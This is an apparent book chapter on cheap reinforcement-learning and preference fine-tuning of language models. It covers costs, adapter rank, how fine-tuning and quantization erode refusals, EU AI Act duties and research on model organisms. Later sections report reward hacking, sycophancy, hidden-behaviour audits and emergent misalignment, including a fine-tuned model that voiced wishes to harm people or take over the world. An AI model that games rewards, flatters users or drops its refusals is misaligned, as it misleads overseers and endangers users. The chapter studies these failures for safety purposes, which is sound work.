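| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the common form of GRPO, which includes the division in the last column. The division only doubles the advantages here, but it has a larger effect on uneven groups. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, it raises the correct answer's advantage from 0.75 to 1.73.

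Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, use the version without the division. Apart from the penalty for drifting from the reference model, training maximizes the group's average of

$$\min\big(q\,A,\ \text{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $q$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a correct answer from the table contributes 0.5 at first and 0.6 once it has become 20% more likely. Raising its probability further gains nothing, as in PPO.

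The group average is cruder than PPO's value model because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer contains a mistaken step but ends correctly, the update reinforces that step too. Such errors in assigning credit tend to average out over many answers.

If the policy solves a problem only 5% of the time, every answer will receive the same reward in 81% of groups of four and 44% of groups of 16, and those groups provide no training signal. At a success rate of 50%, this happens in only 12.5% of groups of four. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book of experiments on small numbers of data-centre GPUs, therefore recommends testing the model before training and choosing problems that it solves 20% to 80% of the time.

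For the fully trained 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example, GRPO with a checking program needs 144 GB instead of PPO's 288 GB because it keeps only the policy and the reference model. Adapters can share one frozen model, so GRPO saves less memory with them, and its bigger advantage may be having one fewer model to train and tune.

### What generation costs

To generate an answer, the card has to read all the model's weights from memory once per token. An RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 TB per second, so an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits can generate a single answer at no more than about 110 tokens per second. Generating many answers together is much more efficient, because each pass over the weights produces a token for every answer. The training step is faster per token because the whole answer already exists and the card can process its tokens together.

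Generation's share of the total time is less clear. Verma says it takes most of the time, but elsewhere describes generation and training as comparable. From component timings, he estimates that running the two phases at the same time on separate GPUs would shorten each step by 25% to 50%. Overlapping them can save at most the length of the shorter phase, so his estimate implies that generation takes between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

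Long answers also take up memory. As the model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Verma found that the cache had room for about 245,000 tokens on an 80 GB H100 running a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model at 16 bits. The table shows how many answers fit at once and includes a calculation for Llama 3.1 8B on a card with 10 GB left for the cache.

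| Tokens per answer | 14B model on an H100 | 8B model with a 10 GB cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 239 | 74 |
| 2,048 | 120 | 37 |
| 8,192 | 30 | 9 |
| 32,768 | 7 | 2 |

Software can generate a group too large for the cache in several rounds, so a small cache slows generation more than it limits group size. The training step is less flexible. Without a fused kernel, the output scores in the earlier DPO budget would take 12.6 GB for a single answer of 8,192 tokens. Unsloth's software can also free the generation engine's memory during training. Verma reports that this raised the maximum text length from about 3,600 to 6,100 tokens for a 32-billion-weight model with an adapter.

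Compressing the model only for generation is riskier, because GRPO assumes that the model it updates also generated the answers. Verma compared compressed versions of a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model with the 16-bit original. An 8-bit version gave nearly the same probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.0055 per token. A 4-bit version chose a different token 43% of the time, had a divergence of 6.86 and was slightly slower. A divergence that large suggests something besides rounding went wrong, and Verma acknowledges that the two versions used different 16-bit number formats. A QLoRA run can avoid the mismatch by generating and training with the same 4-bit weights.

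### What small budgets have achieved

TinyZero, released by researchers at Berkeley in January 2025, was an early low-cost reproduction of DeepSeek's approach. Its main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights learned to try out combinations and check them for under $30 of computing, while a model with 0.5 billion weights only guessed. The team found that PPO worked about as well as GRPO at this size.

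Tina, from April 2025, combined reinforcement learning with LoRA on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its best version solved 13 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 (43.3%), with a sampling error of about 9 percentage points. Training and evaluating that version on two L40S cards cost $9, excluding the other runs from which the researchers picked it. All their experiments together cost $526, a more realistic budget for someone who has to find the right settings.

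QeRL (October 2025) trains an adapter on a frozen 4-bit model and uses the same compressed weights to generate answers. It made generation more than 1.5 times as fast and ran reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-weight model with one H100. A 7-billion-weight model scored 90.8% on GSM8K, matching full fine-tuning. QeRL suggests that rounding errors help by making the model try more varied answers.

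Verma wanted to use QeRL's 4-bit format, but the software expanded the weights to 16 bits on an H100, so he used QLoRA's format instead. With a 32-billion-weight model, the 4-bit run averaged 52.5% on AIME 2024 over four seeds and the 16-bit run averaged 50.0%, which is not a significant difference. In an earlier comparison using one seed, the 16-bit run was 6.7 points ahead. The four-seed result supports the claim that 4-bit training works about as well as 16-bit training at that size, but it doesn't test the supposed benefit of rounding errors.

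Rottman and colleagues used hardware closer to a workstation, a single V100, which is a 32 GB data-centre card from 2017. They trained adapters on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and each run of 300 updates on GSM8K problems took between 87 minutes and about 6 hours. Verma's run of about 300 updates on a 4-billion-weight model took 28 hours on a much faster H100. The number of updates is therefore a poor guide to training time unless the number and length of the answers are also known.

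Rottman and colleagues also tested whether adapters need GRPO's drift penalty. Without it, the reference model no longer has to process each answer, which saved 7 to 20 minutes on average, or about 5% to 11%. Accuracy hardly changed. When they removed the penalty from full fine-tuning of the Gemma model, the reward collapsed to zero, while a rank-16 adapter earned nearly the same reward with or without it.

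They take this as evidence that a low rank itself limits drift. But each result comes from one seed, and they kept the training settings fixed. Full fine-tuning usually needs a learning rate about a tenth of LoRA's, so it may have collapsed because the shared rate was too high. The comparison is still a good reason to try a short run without the penalty when training a small adapter.

### Rank matters more than the theory suggests

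If each answer supplies only about one bit of new information, tiny adapters should be enough. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze tested this with prime-rl, an open training tool that kalomaze helps build. The first experiments used a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and two H100s, one for generation and one for training. Each training step had room for four text sequences with an adapter, but only one with full fine-tuning.

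A rank-1 adapter learned to sort names alphabetically almost as well as full fine-tuning did. Ranks 1 and 4 lagged behind ranks 16 and 64 at putting scrambled sentences in order, but they were still improving when that experiment ended after 100 updates, so they may only have needed more training. The gaps were wider on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Part of the gap may come from the scaling rule. With LoRA's standard factor of $\alpha/r$, runs with different ranks have the same learning curve early in training, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* notes. kalomaze used $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead, which makes the correction eight times as strong at rank 64 and leaves it unchanged at rank 1. The high-rank adapters may have learned faster partly because they took larger steps.

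*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (December 2025) also found that very small adapters hurt mathematical reasoning. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. The study compared more than 12 kinds of adapter on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. DoRA and two other variants beat ordinary LoRA, while PiSSA and MiLoRA failed. The failures are probably more useful to know about than the small wins, because hyperparameter tuning often explains a new adapter's lead.

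Liu and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning using SRPO, a method that gives the model feedback on every token instead of GRPO's single reward per answer. The model reviews its own attempt and writes short notes on what went wrong. It then writes a new answer without the notes in its prompt, and scores each token of that answer with the notes included.

| Qwen3 8B, trained with SRPO | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Reported memory |
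|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.3% | 81.2% | 64 GB |
| Adapter, rank 128 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 22 GB |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 70.0% | 79.4% | 18 GB |

The rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the full fine-tuning score on AIME, a gap of 1.6 points, or only about half of one problem. Full fine-tuning scored higher on both tests, which suggests that the adapter causes a small but real loss in performance. The memory figures are harder to interpret. Full fine-tuning of 8 billion weights should take 128 GB by the standard count, and the reported 104 million adapter weights are less than a third of what rank 128 on every large matrix would require. Liu and colleagues also trained on eight H100s, so the result doesn't show that the method can run on a 24 GB card.

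Rank 1 saves too little memory to justify the risk. Even at rank 32, the default in Thinking Machines' hosted service, an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B takes only about 1.4 GB, including its optimizer values.

### What full fine-tuning can damage

Full fine-tuning did much worse than an adapter in one of Verma's experiments. He trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics, then tested it on AIME 2024 in thinking mode, where the model writes out long reasoning before its answer. Full fine-tuning lowered the score from 45.8% to 22.2%, and a second full run, with 8-bit weights, lowered it to 35.0%. A model with a 4-bit base and an adapter scored 46.7%.

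Verma attributes the damage to changes in the embedding and output layers, which his adapter left frozen. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because he tested the fully fine-tuned 16-bit model after 200 updates and the adapter after 100, and because full fine-tuning also changed all the remaining weights. A run that froze only those two layers would be a better test. The book's own evidence list marks the finding as still needing verification.

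A different test could have hidden the loss, because on the same AIME problems the 14-billion-weight model appeared to gain 16.7 points when it always picked the most probable token instead of using thinking mode. Anyone running a narrow reinforcement learning project should therefore test the model in the mode people will use, including on abilities that the rewards didn't cover.

### How much the base model already knew

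GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model generates, so part of any gain may come from making existing abilities more reliable. Verma tested this on 30 maths problems. After training, the model's average single-attempt success rate rose by 2.1 points. But with 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 20 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19. Thirty problems are too few to generalize from, and longer training on more varied tasks might add abilities that this run did not.

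*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, while training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from bringing out habits the model already had. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. A result on a Qwen model alone is therefore weak evidence that a reward taught the model anything, and a run with random rewards is a useful control.

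Tina's starting model had already trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The Tina researchers suggest that the adapter mostly learned the format of good reasoning and that the model already had the knowledge. The $9 therefore paid for a last step that depended on far more expensive training by others. Somebody with one GPU can still benefit by choosing a base model that sometimes succeeds and training it to succeed more often.

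### Human preferences need a judge

All these projects relied mainly on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems and puzzles. These checks need almost no memory and give the same result every time, but they can still reward the wrong behaviour. In one run, Verma trained an agent to search for information, and the reward rose for 1,302 updates while the accuracy of its answers fell.

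No program can check whether an answer is kind, clear or suitably cautious, so GRPO needs a reward model or an LLM judge to score these qualities. A second 8-billion-weight model takes about 6 GB of memory in 4-bit form, or 16 GB at 16 bits, and has to score every new answer. A run of 300 updates, with 32 prompts per update and eight answers per prompt, produces 76,800 answers. Without a reward model, an LLM judge must score each one, whereas DPO can reuse a public set of preference pairs at no extra cost.

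Dividing by the standard deviation also makes GRPO sensitive to noise in the reward model's scores. Suppose the reward model gives four almost equally good answers 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. The average is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as for two correct and two wrong maths answers. If the small differences reflect length or an accidental preference for a phrase, the update reinforces them as strongly as it would reinforce correctness. Leaving out the division, or skipping groups with nearly equal scores, reduces the problem.

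For preference tuning on one GPU, iterated DPO is usually easier to fit, because the judge and the model being trained don't have to be in memory at the same time. GRPO makes more sense when a program can check the quality that matters, or when a project combines preferences with checkable requirements such as a word limit.

### Buying, renting or using a hosted service

Memory chips became scarce in late 2025 as AI data centres bought more of them, and by early 2026 shops were commonly asking well over the $2,000 launch price for an RTX 5090. Strong demand had kept the card's price high before the shortage, so memory costs explain only part of the increase. For a buyer in late 2026, the launch price is a historical baseline rather than a current price.

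Whether buying a card makes sense depends on how many hours it will run. An RTX 5090 draws about 575 watts at full load, which costs 12 cents an hour if electricity is $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. If a similar card rents for $0.50 an hour, a $2,000 card pays for itself after about 5,300 hours, or seven months of continuous use. At $4,000, it takes more than 14 months. Both estimates ignore the cost of the rest of the computer and the card's resale value.

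Renting therefore suits a single project better, especially one that needs a larger card for a short time. The Tina paper bases its costs on a rate of $1 per hour for each L40S. At $3 an hour for an H100, Verma's 28-hour run would cost $84. He advises adding 20% to 30% for failed runs and warns that testing can cost more than expected. For his search agent, one full test took 68 minutes, compared with about 50 seconds for an update.

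Users of a hosted service don't have to manage GPUs. With Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, the user writes the training loop and the company runs the model on its own hardware. Tinker trains only adapters, so the company's claim that low-rank adapters are enough for reinforcement learning also supports its product. The experiments on harder tasks only partly confirm that claim.

Tinker charges by the token, so longer answers cost more. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the run with 76,800 answers would generate about 77 million tokens, and each $1 in the combined price of generation and training per million tokens would add $77 to the cost of the run. At 8,000 tokens per answer, it would add $614. Whether Tinker is cheaper than a rented card therefore depends mostly on answer length and on how busy the user can keep the card. With an owned card, confidential preference data never has to leave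 the machine.

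## How well does cheaply trained behaviour hold up?

A model that behaves well after training may behave differently after further training, after compression to fit on a laptop, or on prompts unlike its training data. Repeating the training with another random seed may also produce a model that behaves differently. Behaviour trained with an adapter on one GPU is not clearly more fragile in these ways than behaviour from full fine-tuning. But people with small budgets are less likely to notice a failure, because looking for one takes extra training runs and evaluation. Most of the research measures whether chat models refuse harmful requests.

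### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Most people with a workstation start from a developer's chat model, which already refuses many harmful requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that further training can partly undo this, even on data that contains nothing harmful. They trained copies of two chat models for one pass over either Alpaca or Dolly, another public set of everyday instructions. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score.

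| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The Llama runs used full fine-tuning at the officially recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes over the data did not necessarily. The small-batch result is a concern for LoRA users because adapters learn best with small batches.

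A year later, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the untuned base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, and the base model had learned that pattern in pretraining. Safety training therefore only has to make the opening words likely. On harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of the chat and base models differed most at the first few tokens.

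RLHF encourages this shortcut because it scores answers that the model itself writes. Once nearly all of those answers open with a refusal, they rarely contain a harmful continuation to penalize. If later training makes a helpful opening more likely, little else prevents a harmful answer.

The same weakness probably affects DPO. In an ordinary preference dataset, both answers usually begin by complying with the request, and the drift penalty covers only the recorded answers, so the loss doesn't protect the model's refusals of requests outside the dataset. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations that may also be partly right, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights and that a model easily reverts towards what it learned in its much larger pretraining.

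Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes it to poor training settings. On Llama models, a better choice of learning rate, batch size and number of updates cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%. The study counted unsafe answers by searching for keywords, which can miss an unsafe answer that begins with an apology.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on four chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They used five harmless datasets and four adapter configurations, and tested every model after each of five epochs. Harmful answers generally increased in the first two epochs and then declined. By the end, the two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before training, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model was safer, and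 only the 1-billion-weight Llama was less safe on average. A typical DPO run lasts one to three epochs, so it could stop when harmful answers are most frequent.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found no such recovery. Harmful answers kept increasing throughout training, although the rise was smaller on maths and code data. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a protective training method, reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had used the same model and dataset, but the training settings, test prompts and judges differed, so a published result is a poor guide to what a particular run will do. It is safer to give the model the same harmful requests before and after training and compare the answers.

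People can also strip out a model's refusals on purpose, and the developer of an open model cannot prevent it.

### Does the adapter protect refusals, or the gentler training?

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but it didn't preserve refusals better in the most direct comparison. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, by training it on another model's responses. Jailbreaks succeeded 5.0% of the time before training, 21.6% after training with LoRA and 19.8% after full fine-tuning. Models with 12 to 14 billion weights also became less safe.

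The full run used a lower learning rate, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the adapter from that of the learning rate. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that an adapter keeps a model close to its starting point, and that a moderate learning rate with moderate training time does the same. When a model was fully fine-tuned at a high learning rate in its experiments, the model's safety declined faster and its general answers also got worse.

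Liu and colleagues' results support this view for forgetting, because full fine-tuning also forgot less at a lower learning rate, but they didn't measure refusals. Alderete and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for both methods, but their model only labelled requests as safe or unsafe, so they didn't test refusals either. None of these 2026 studies ran a decisive test, which would tune the same chat model both ways, search the learning rate separately for each, and compare refusals between models that had improved equally.

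### Adding refusals with a rank-1 adapter

A low rank does seem to help add refusals to a model without weakening its other abilities. Models trained to reason step by step often become less safe. Later safety training restores their refusals but tends to lower their reasoning scores, a trade-off known as the safety tax.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether adapters could make reasoning models safer without lowering their scores on other tasks. They trained three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on harmful questions paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning and rank-1 adapters made the models about equally safe. Full fine-tuning lowered their scores in mathematics, science and programming, while the adapters kept them close to the original level. On the 14-billion-weight model, adapting only 16 of the 48 layers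 worked almost as well, provided they were the middle ones.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that refusing is a simple change and reasoning a complex ability. Earlier research had found that one or a few directions in a model's internal results largely control refusal. Full fine-tuning nevertheless changed most layers along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, so many of its changes may have been unnecessary. They analysed a simplified linear model in which an adapter's rank exceeds what the new task needs by $\Delta$. The resulting loss on the old task is at most about

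$$C\,\frac{\Delta}{d}$$

Here $C$ is the loss of a model that has no ability at the old task, and $d$ measures how many directions the old ability is spread over. If the adapter's rank is 3 higher than necessary, it raises the loss on the old task by at most 3% of $C$ when $d$ is 100, but by up to 30% when $d$ is 10.

In the same analysis, full fine-tuning forgets the old task completely. But the proof assumes that training runs to full convergence. A short full fine-tuning run at a low learning rate stops well before that point, so the theory doesn't show that an adapter is better than this kind of run.

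This explanation predicts that adapters will do worse when the ability to be preserved is simple. When the researchers added refusals to Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. They attribute this to instruction following being simpler than reasoning. However, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports success with safety adapters on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also not a reasoning model, so the Qwen model's small size may have been the problem. The Llama adapters worked along directions almost unrelated to the model's own. Shuttleworth and colleagues linked similar directions, which they call intruder dimensions, to forgetting, but the Llama model kept its general abilities.

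Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested refusals with plainly worded harmful questions and no jailbreaks. A model could pass such a test by changing only the opening words of its answers, so the result doesn't show that refusals from a rank-1 adapter are hard to bypass.

### What compression does to refusals

Home users often compress a model again after training so that it runs on a laptop or a small graphics card. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their compressed copies. One test supplied the first words of a compliant answer and measured how often the model continued it. Another used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model start its own answer.

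Two of the three models changed at 4 bits, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%, according to an LLM judge. Human labels suggested a larger increase of 19.4 points, but with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33 points. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

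The 8-bit copies showed no overall change in either direction, although their answers to 3% to 10% of the prompts in the first test were labelled differently. A single different token can change the rest of a long answer, so showing that compression weakened a model requires a change in the overall rate, not just a few changed answers.

Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise gave shifts that averaged close to zero. Halving the real errors roughly halved the Llama model's shift, and reversing their sign reversed it. The shift therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which may be why earlier studies of 4-bit models reached different conclusions.

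*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared more formats on six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The table shows the largest change in refusals, up or down, that an LLM judge found for any model.

| Format | Nominal bits | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
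| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |

The first six are formats for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Kaya also found that Q4_K_M changed neither of the two models it was tested on, so the studies' results agree for one of the most common home formats. But one of Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M models failed the wider safety checks.

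The AWQ and GPTQ results are harder to interpret. The AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B had a refusal rate on harmful requests 62 points lower than the original's, yet its ordinary answers scored 8 points higher for similarity to reference texts. Compression alone probably wouldn't improve a model that much, so something else, such as the prompt format, may have differed between the two versions. The result still shows that a model can score well on answer quality after losing many of its refusals.

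*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar mismatch when Qwen2.5 7B was quantized to 4 bits. The model refused 30.7% of harmful medical requests, down from 37.3% at 16 bits, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell by only 1.7%. Refusal rates varied far more between models, from 10.2% to 74.9% across the five tested at 16 bits.

Some programs also compress the key-value cache during generation. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of 320 harmful requests with an uncompressed cache, 65.0% with a 4-bit cache and 34.7% with a 2-bit cache. Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell by only 2 points with a 4-bit cache, but the model answered a fifth of the requests it had refused with an uncompressed cache and refused some that it had answered.

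These studies compressed models as their developers had released them, whereas a QLoRA user first trains an adapter on 4-bit weights. The user may then merge the adapter into the 16-bit original and compress the result in another format, which introduces rounding errors that were not present during training. If the exact errors matter as much as Kaya found, the user should test the compressed file as well as the uncompressed model. An 8-bit copy is safer if it fits. For a model with 8 billion weights, it takes about 8.5 GB, compared with 5 GB for Q4_K_M.

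### Prompts unlike the training data

A model can also carry a habit from its training data into situations where the habit makes no sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no questions, which are answered with a single letter or word. Some of the Qwen models then gave equally short answers to harmful requests. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Reading a few of the replies would have shown that the apparent loss of safety was a loss of the ability to answer.

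Kaya's results also depended on the kind of prompt. The Qwen model's increase in harmful answers did not appear on the jailbreak prompts. The Llama model's decrease disappeared when the same jailbreak prompts included the start of a compliant answer. In the 2023 experiments, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected. A small test set that leaves out such topics could miss the damage. Narrow training can even change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment, which the next section covers.

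### What a single run leaves unknown

A random seed determines an adapter's starting numbers and the order of the training examples. Alderete and colleagues trained their safety classifier with 15 different seeds. At a learning rate fixed in advance, the LoRA models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.99 points. With that much variation, single runs of two equally good recipes would differ by more than 2.8 points about a third of the time. After the team tuned the learning rate, the standard deviation fell to 0.65 points.

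The fixed learning rate also lowered LoRA's validation accuracy by 3.4 points compared with its best rate, but lowered full fine-tuning's by only 0.2 points. Someone who can do only one training run therefore takes a bigger risk with LoRA. But in Pandey's five repeated runs on BERT, forgetting varied more under full fine-tuning (4.8 points) than under LoRA (1.4 points), although those adapters had learned little.

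Small test sets add uncertainty. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained OPT-350M, a 350-million-weight model, on Google's Colab service. After DPO with an adapter, the share of harmless answers fell from 42% to 36%, but the test had only 50 prompts, so the counts were 21 and 18. Each percentage has a sampling error of about 7 points, so the test can't show whether DPO made the model less safe. The gain in helpfulness, from 11 helpful answers to 23, is much less likely to be chance.

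A model that gives no harmful answers on 50 test prompts could still have a true rate as high as about 6%. If it gives none on 330 prompts, the limit falls to 0.9%. For somebody who can't repeat the training, a larger test is the easiest improvement, since generating a few hundred answers takes minutes. But a larger test can't show whether another seed or learning rate would have produced a better model, or whether the run had already gone on long enough to over-optimize.

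### Which losses come from the small budget?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals whether it updates all the weights or only adapters, and in the Gemma comparison the damage was nearly equal. Compression also changes the behaviour of models trained in data centres, so a company that releases a 4-bit copy of its own model has the same reason to test that copy as a hobbyist does.

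Model size is more closely tied to the budget. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, only the 1-billion-weight Llama ended up less safe on average, and Kadadekar also found the largest drops in refusals on a 1-billion-weight Llama. People whose computers have little memory are more likely to choose such small models, compress them to 4 bits or fewer per weight, and skip the search for a learning rate.

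People with small budgets are also tempted to leave out safety data, although adding some takes little extra compute. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, researchers took 5% of the data from an earlier safety stage, had the trained model write new responses to it, and mixed these into the GSM8K training data. This helped the model retain its earlier safety training. Doing the same on a workstation takes one extra generation run.

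### Who is responsible for the modified model?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, somebody who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that takes a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

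A small DPO run falls far short of this. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Suppose a user runs one epoch of DPO on 60,000 pairs, with 2,048 tokens per pair. The reference model adds two operations per weight and token, for a total of eight:

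$$8 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (60{,}000 \times 2{,}048) \approx 7.9 \times 10^{18}$$

This is about 0.001% of the original training compute and 1/30,000 of the threshold. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of $10^{23}$ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The example uses about 1/4,000 of that.

In practice, hardly anyone who modifies a model on a workstation becomes a model provider under these guidelines. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one. Someone who builds the modified model into a product may also have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems.

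The computing power used to modify a model is a reasonable measure of how much capability the change could add, but a poor measure of how much it changes refusals. Fine-tuning Llama 2 with one pass over the Alpaca dataset took a tiny fraction of the model's original training compute, yet it raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%. Compression involves little or no training. After either fine-tuning or compression, the developer's safety tests no longer describe the model that people use, and under the guidelines nobody has a provider's duty to repeat those tests.

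That leaves the publisher of the model or adapter, who knows which data and settings went into it. A useful model page would name the base model and training data, give refusal rates on the same prompts before and after training, and list the compressed versions the publisher has tested.

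## What can alignment researchers learn from models they can train themselves?

Low-compute tuning also lets researchers deliberately train an adapter that gives a chat model a known flaw, then study how the flaw arises or whether a test can detect it. They call the flawed model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have looked for it in models with half a billion to 671 billion weights, which makes it a good test of whether findings from small models hold for large ones.

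### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Researchers can train a flaw into a model with very little data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes rank-32 adapters that gave models several flaws. Reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) took about 1,000 examples. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) took about 20 examples and ten passes over them.

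Researchers can train and audit flawed models on modest hardware. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained five flawed models and five controls, each in about two hours on one H100. It then tested an auditing method that trains a limited set of a suspect model's weights to bring out a hidden tendency. The 993 auditing runs on the flawed models took 291 GPU-hours, or about $870 at $3 an hour.

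The researcher knows in advance which of these models are flawed, so they can count how often a test misses a flaw or raises a false alarm. Controls are essential because training a model towards a bad behaviour can create that behaviour as well as reveal it. This auditing method also works only if the auditor already knows which tendency to look for.

Another approach compares a model's internal results with and without the adapter. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) runs both versions on a small set of standard prompts and subtracts the averages:

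$$v = \mu_{\text{adapter}} - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

Software then removes the component of each activation along $v$ while the model generates text. If this stops the unwanted behaviour and removing random directions doesn't, the adapter has probably concentrated the flaw in that direction. If removing random directions works equally well, the change may be spread across the weights, and the paper recommends changing the training instead.

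### Insecure code and harmful answers

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security holes, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In some, it said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not do this. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked for the interesting answers they produced, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

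Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. On the same eight questions, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code. The 7.5% figure is little more than a third of the rate in the original experiment. The insecure-code model still refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, so the refusal tests in the previous section would have missed the problem almost entirely.

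The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. The insecure-code model scored 32 points lower for alignment than the secure-code model when asked for a wish, but less than 3 points lower when the user said they were bored. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that the rate also depends on the judge and its thresholds, and that common tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment. They scored eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, using eight open models and 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall rates sometimes behaved very differently, so a small and a large model with the same rate may not have the same problem.

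### Half a billion weights and a rank-1 adapter

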